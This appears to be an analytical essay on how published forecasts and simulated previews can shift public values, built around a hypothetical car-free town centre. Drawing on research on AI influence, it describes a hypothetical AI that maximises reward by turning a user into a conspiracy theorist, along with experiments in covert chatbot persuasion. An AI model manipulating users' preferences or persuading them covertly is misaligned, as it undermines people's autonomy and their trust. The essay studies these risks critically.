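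The emergency study is good evidence for her view. The team learned from the simulation's mistakes, because staff who saw a crowd without families or wheelchair users mentioned things they hadn't thought to say in interviews. The team also learned which changes seemed to matter without needing to know exactly how long an evacuation would take. But they trusted the simulation with unfamiliar emergencies only after it had matched a routine exit, so exploring with it still depended on some accuracy.

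Officials have explored simulated societies before. *Limits to Simulated Growth* (Recht, 2026) recounts how the engineer Jay Forrester made the case for them in 1971. Forrester argued that policymakers always rely on models, usually mental ones, and that a computer model at least has explicit assumptions that people can adjust. His simulations of cities indicated that job training and low-cost housing were making poor areas worse. Recht remarks that a dispassionate observer might say the simulation matched Forrester's politics.

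Forrester's world model predicted catastrophe by 2071 unless governments curbed population growth and conserved resources. A team led by Dennis Meadows used his simulator for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which sold 12 million copies. Recht says the catastrophe did not happen, although Forrester's date is still 45 years away. Feedback was Forrester's central subject, but his model left out how the millions of people who read about its results might react. If they changed how many children they had or how governments used resources, the warning would have been partly self-defeating, but we can't tell from Recht's account whether they did.

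Recht also cites the historian Kevin Baker, who argues that being able to adjust a simulation made people trust it more. Recht sees the same appeal in today's simulated people, who will answer any question a user thinks of. This is a problem if exploration is meant to be a safeguard, because someone who has tried fifty scenarios may feel she understands a town when she has only learned how the model responds. Chen concedes that exploration can produce false confidence as easily as insight.

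People also act on an exploratory set of possibilities, even though it can't be wrong in the way a single forecast can. Someone has to choose which policies, outcomes and assumptions to include, and the earlier history of climate scenarios suggests that these choices can affect what governments consider possible. Residents may also treat one vivid scenario as the forecast, and what they see could even change what they value.

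Exploration works better if officials can vary the audience's reaction too. In the second town, the analyst could show the council that the simulation settles at anywhere from 45 to 90 percent of households joining as the slope goes from 0.8 to 0.95. That range is too wide to be of much use as a prediction, but the council would learn from it, before publishing anything, that its choice of number could largely decide how many households joined.

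## Previews that change the values used to judge them

A council can judge a heating network by its effect on household bills, whatever the preview predicted, but it has no such independent measure when people use a preview to decide what to value. Suppose a town is considering closing its centre to cars. Residents disagree about how much quiet streets matter compared with being able to drive to the shops, and many aren't sure. The council's simulation previews life a year after the closure, including the share of residents who will approve of it.

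Residents are more likely to come to approve of the closure if they read that their neighbours will. If the council publishes a forecast *p*, the share who approve a year later is 0.28 + 0.6*p*. Without a preview, residents expect 30 percent to approve, and 46 percent do. The only published forecast that would be accurate is 70 percent, because the formula then gives 70 percent approval. Publishing it turns approval from a minority view into a majority view without any false statement.

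If the preview doesn't put anyone off, 46 of every 100 residents approve either way, 30 disapprove either way, and 24 approve only if they see the preview. Some of these 24 may take their neighbours' approval as evidence that the closure will work well, and some may want to fit in. Others may picture a year of quiet streets and find that they care more about quiet than they thought. Only those who come to care more about quiet have changed their values, but an approval survey would count all 24 the same way.

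### Why accuracy cannot settle what to show

The example has one fixed point, so if the council publishes a forecast of approval, the only accurate number is 70 percent. But the council could also keep its forecast private, in which case 46 percent would be accurate, or preview the streets and shops and leave approval out. All three options are accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the council should choose, even though they can lead to different majorities.

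Most residents will be glad of the closure if they see the forecast and sorry about it if they don't, so unlike in a bank run, there is no outcome that nearly everyone prefers.

Publishing 46 percent, the approval level if nobody read a forecast, wouldn't be neutral either, because it would raise approval to about 56 percent. Only a forecast of 30 percent, which residents already expected, would leave approval unchanged, and it would be false because approval would be 46 percent. A published forecast of approval can be both accurate and neutral only if people already expected the right number.

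### Whose values should count

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in choices that change the person who makes them. L. A. Paul calls such choices "transformative", and her main example is becoming a parent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, she argues that you can't know beforehand what parenthood will be like for you and that it will change what you care about, so you can't compare life with and without a child in the usual way. She concludes that nobody can make such decisions rationally.

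Paul thinks that other people's testimony can't tell you what your life would be like after a new experience, so a preview may not be able to either. A preview may also change your values before you have had the experience. Paul's argument is weaker for a car-free centre, since residents can visit one in another town.

In *Choosing the self we want to be*, Paul advises people to consider both who they are now and who they want to become. This leaves open what to do when the two conflict, which is the subject of Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018).

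The council could judge its plans by the values residents held before the preview, so that it couldn't use the preview to manufacture approval. The main objection is that people's earlier values may be a bad guide to a life they will live with different ones. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today, so by his present values he should pay, even though he probably won't enjoy it at ninety.

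Judging a choice by the values people end up with avoids this, but it can justify choices that seem plainly wrong. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus that would give a child she conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around forty, but there would be no risk if she waited three months. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child and be glad she had that child and not another. Her later gladness seems a poor reason not to wait. The problem is worse for a council that controls the preview, because it could produce a majority for the closure by showing any forecast above about 37 percent.

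Judging a choice by the values a person will hold after making it may also give no stable answer. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and she would wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Acting on either answer undermines it, just as the regulator's reaction falsified every forecast of a bank's failure.

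Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves and taking a weighted average of their values. Suppose Aneri rates a job in conservation 7.5 out of 10. She rates a job in the police 4 by her present values and 8 by the values she would pick up there. The police job scores higher only if her later values get more than 87.5 percent of the weight. Averaging makes the conflict explicit, but the result depends on the weights and on whether ratings by different selves are comparable. A council that wanted the closure could justify it by giving later values more weight.

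A more cautious standard is to act only if people approve by both their earlier and their later values. The objection is that this favours whatever is already in place. The town would reject the closure even if residents would later have liked it. The same standard would block a proposal to reopen the centre if it were already closed to cars and most people had come to prefer it that way.

Finally, people could judge the process that changed their values instead of comparing the old values with the new. In Pettigrew's example, Giang is a serious man who would like to value frivolity a little more, and he could come to do so by spending time with a friend who balances the two well. If he wants this change before it happens, it is hard to see what is wrong with it. Residents could likewise ask for a preview because they want help working out what they care about.

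*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) draws a similar distinction for AI systems, which should account for "legitimate" changes in a user's moral preferences but may ignore others. Telling them apart requires knowing why the preferences changed. For example, a resident who changed their mind because they learned something about traffic has a better claim to be heard than one who adopted the majority's view.

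However, a preview can also change what people think of the process, so someone it has won over may be glad of how it happened. Asking for consent beforehand avoids this, but if Paul is right, people can't fully know what they are agreeing to. Pettigrew (2021) also points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have done little to work out what free choice means for someone whose values are changing. Prior consent is still the most practical way to decide whether to show a preview, because the council can just ask, but it doesn't settle whether to close the centre.

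### A formal treatment

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the same conflict in AI systems that can influence their users' preferences. In its model, the world is in a state *s* and the user is in a "cognitive state" θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's action *a* can change both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>, which scores everything the AI might do, including what it does when the user is in a different state. The designer has to choose which reward function to use for each step.

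In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and seeing a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores doing nothing at −100 and seeing a theory at 100. Over three steps, doing nothing totals 30, while showing him a theory each time totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him.

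Suppose Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but would want the nudges once she had more energy. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, so no rule based only on the scores can give the answer they want in both cases. Similarly, the town's formula, 0.28 + 0.6*p*, could describe either residents who discover that they love quiet streets or residents who follow a fashion.

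Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. For each, the table shows what the AI should do with Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories, and with Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

| Standard | Values that count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Convert him | Push him until the last step |
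| Initial | Those the person starts with | Leave him alone | Push him |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Leave him alone | Push him |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | Those at each moment, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him |
| Privileged | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
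| Unambiguous benefit | Every set the person could come to have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The unambiguous-benefit standard, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows the AI to act only if every set of values rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. It is close to requiring agreement between earlier and later values, and like that requirement, it often allows the AI only to do nothing. It would also stop the AI from nudging Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every standard they consider either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their small, invented examples prove that each standard can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

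One way to measure an AI's influence on a person's values is to compare them with how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. This baseline is close to what would happen if the forecast went unread. By this measure, the accurate preview of the car-free centre has a large influence because it raises approval from 46 to 70 percent.

Later work has tried to limit influence without forbidding it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose caps, of unspecified size, on how fast and how far an AI may move people's preferences from a baseline. They also want people to endorse the result later, and the AI not to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind their preferences. In the town, a cap of 10 percentage points would rule out the accurate forecast of 70 percent but allow a false one of 46 percent. The false forecast might also pass their test for factual errors,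 because residents' expectations would be off by about 10 points instead of 16.

Kanwal and Tran also accept that doing nothing is sometimes the wrong baseline, for example when people's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population and warns that assistants tailored to people's current preferences don't allow for changes in the person or in society.

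### How far AI moves people's views

Experiments on persuasion give some idea of how much AI could shift people's views. The largest effects come from conversations in which an AI openly argues for a position. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a human persuader. A control group chatted about something non-political.

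Across the first two experiments, the AI moved agreement by about 14 points more than the control chat. In the first experiment, it beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though they had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. In the fourth experiment, it raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did.

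Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether an AI could persuade people without their noticing. The researchers gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot and let them get used to it for four weeks. Over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbots argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group kept the ordinary chatbot throughout. A third group also kept the ordinary chatbot, but had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

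The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. Two in five people in the covert group never encountered the subject. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was about a fifth as large as the open conversation's. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the lasting difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, and the earlier experiments suggest that most of it would fade.

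Both studies measured opinions about policies. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) come closer to measuring values. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas and had them fill in a values questionnaire before, immediately after and one task later. Some discussed a dilemma with an AI instructed not to recommend anything or promote any values, while others read a fixed AI-written text. The conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal interests, especially their own success and status, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more than the text did. One task later, the difference had almost disappeared. People's opinions of the AI didn't predict whose priorities had shifted, so asking people whether they trusted a preview might not reveal its influence.

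These experiments show that AI can change what people say they think or value, at least briefly. They don't show what a preview would do, because nobody told participants how many people would come to approve of a policy. We therefore can't use them to judge whether the 0.6 in the town example is realistic. An official preview that people choose to read is more like an open conversation than a covert one, but a published number comes without arguments, and readers can't ask it questions. A preview that let residents question simulated neighbours would be closer to the conversations in the experiments.

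The town example assumes that the reaction to the forecast lasts a year. If the reaction faded in the same proportion as the effect on opinions in the follow-up survey, the accurate forecast would be about 48 percent instead of 70. But if the council published 48 percent and held a vote straight away, about 57 percent might support the closure. The town could then adopt a policy because of a majority that soon disappeared.

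### Testing the safeguards

The council could record residents' values before showing them anything, so that it has the evidence to apply any standard that counts earlier values. It should also ask residents whether they want to see a forecast of approval at all, and how many people they expect to approve, because the unread outcome depends on that expectation. Rahman and colleagues' study shows that before-and-after measurements are feasible. But many residents may not have settled views to record, and Rahman and colleagues cite research in which asking people to reflect on their values was enough to change the priorities they reported.

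If several forecasts of approval would each come true when published alone, the council could publish all of them to show residents that the result is partly up to them. This wouldn't help in the example, which has only one fixed point. Publishing the forecasts together might also make them all wrong. Suppose approval followed the earlier bank-run formula, with fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent. If residents who saw all three reacted as they would to the average, about 52 percent would approve, which matches none of the forecasts.

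The council could instead announce that 46 percent would have approved without the preview and 70 percent will with it. Residents could then see how much of the support came from the preview. But adding the first number could change how they react. If they reacted to the average of the two numbers, only about 63 percent would approve, and the 70 percent forecast would be wrong. The accurate pair would then be 46 and 60 percent, which cuts the preview's effect from 24 points to 14. This seems the most promising way to word a preview, provided the council tests how people react to the pair. But a biased estimate of approval without the preview could mislead residents too.

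Comparing groups who see different previews would provide some of the missing evidence. The council could show one random group nothing, a second the likely effects on streets and shops, and a third those effects plus a forecast of approval. It should survey all three groups again months later to see which effects last. Detecting a difference of 24 points would require about 65 people per group by the usual statistical standards, but detecting one of 3 points would require more than 4,000 per group.

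A small trial would miss the effects of a town-wide announcement, and it could also mislead the people in it. Telling a few hundred residents that 70 percent of the town will approve would be false unless everyone else later saw the same forecast. The council could instead tell them that it expects 70 percent approval if it publishes the forecast to everyone. If only the group that saw the approval forecast then had a majority for the closure, the council could tell those residents so and ask whether they still approved.
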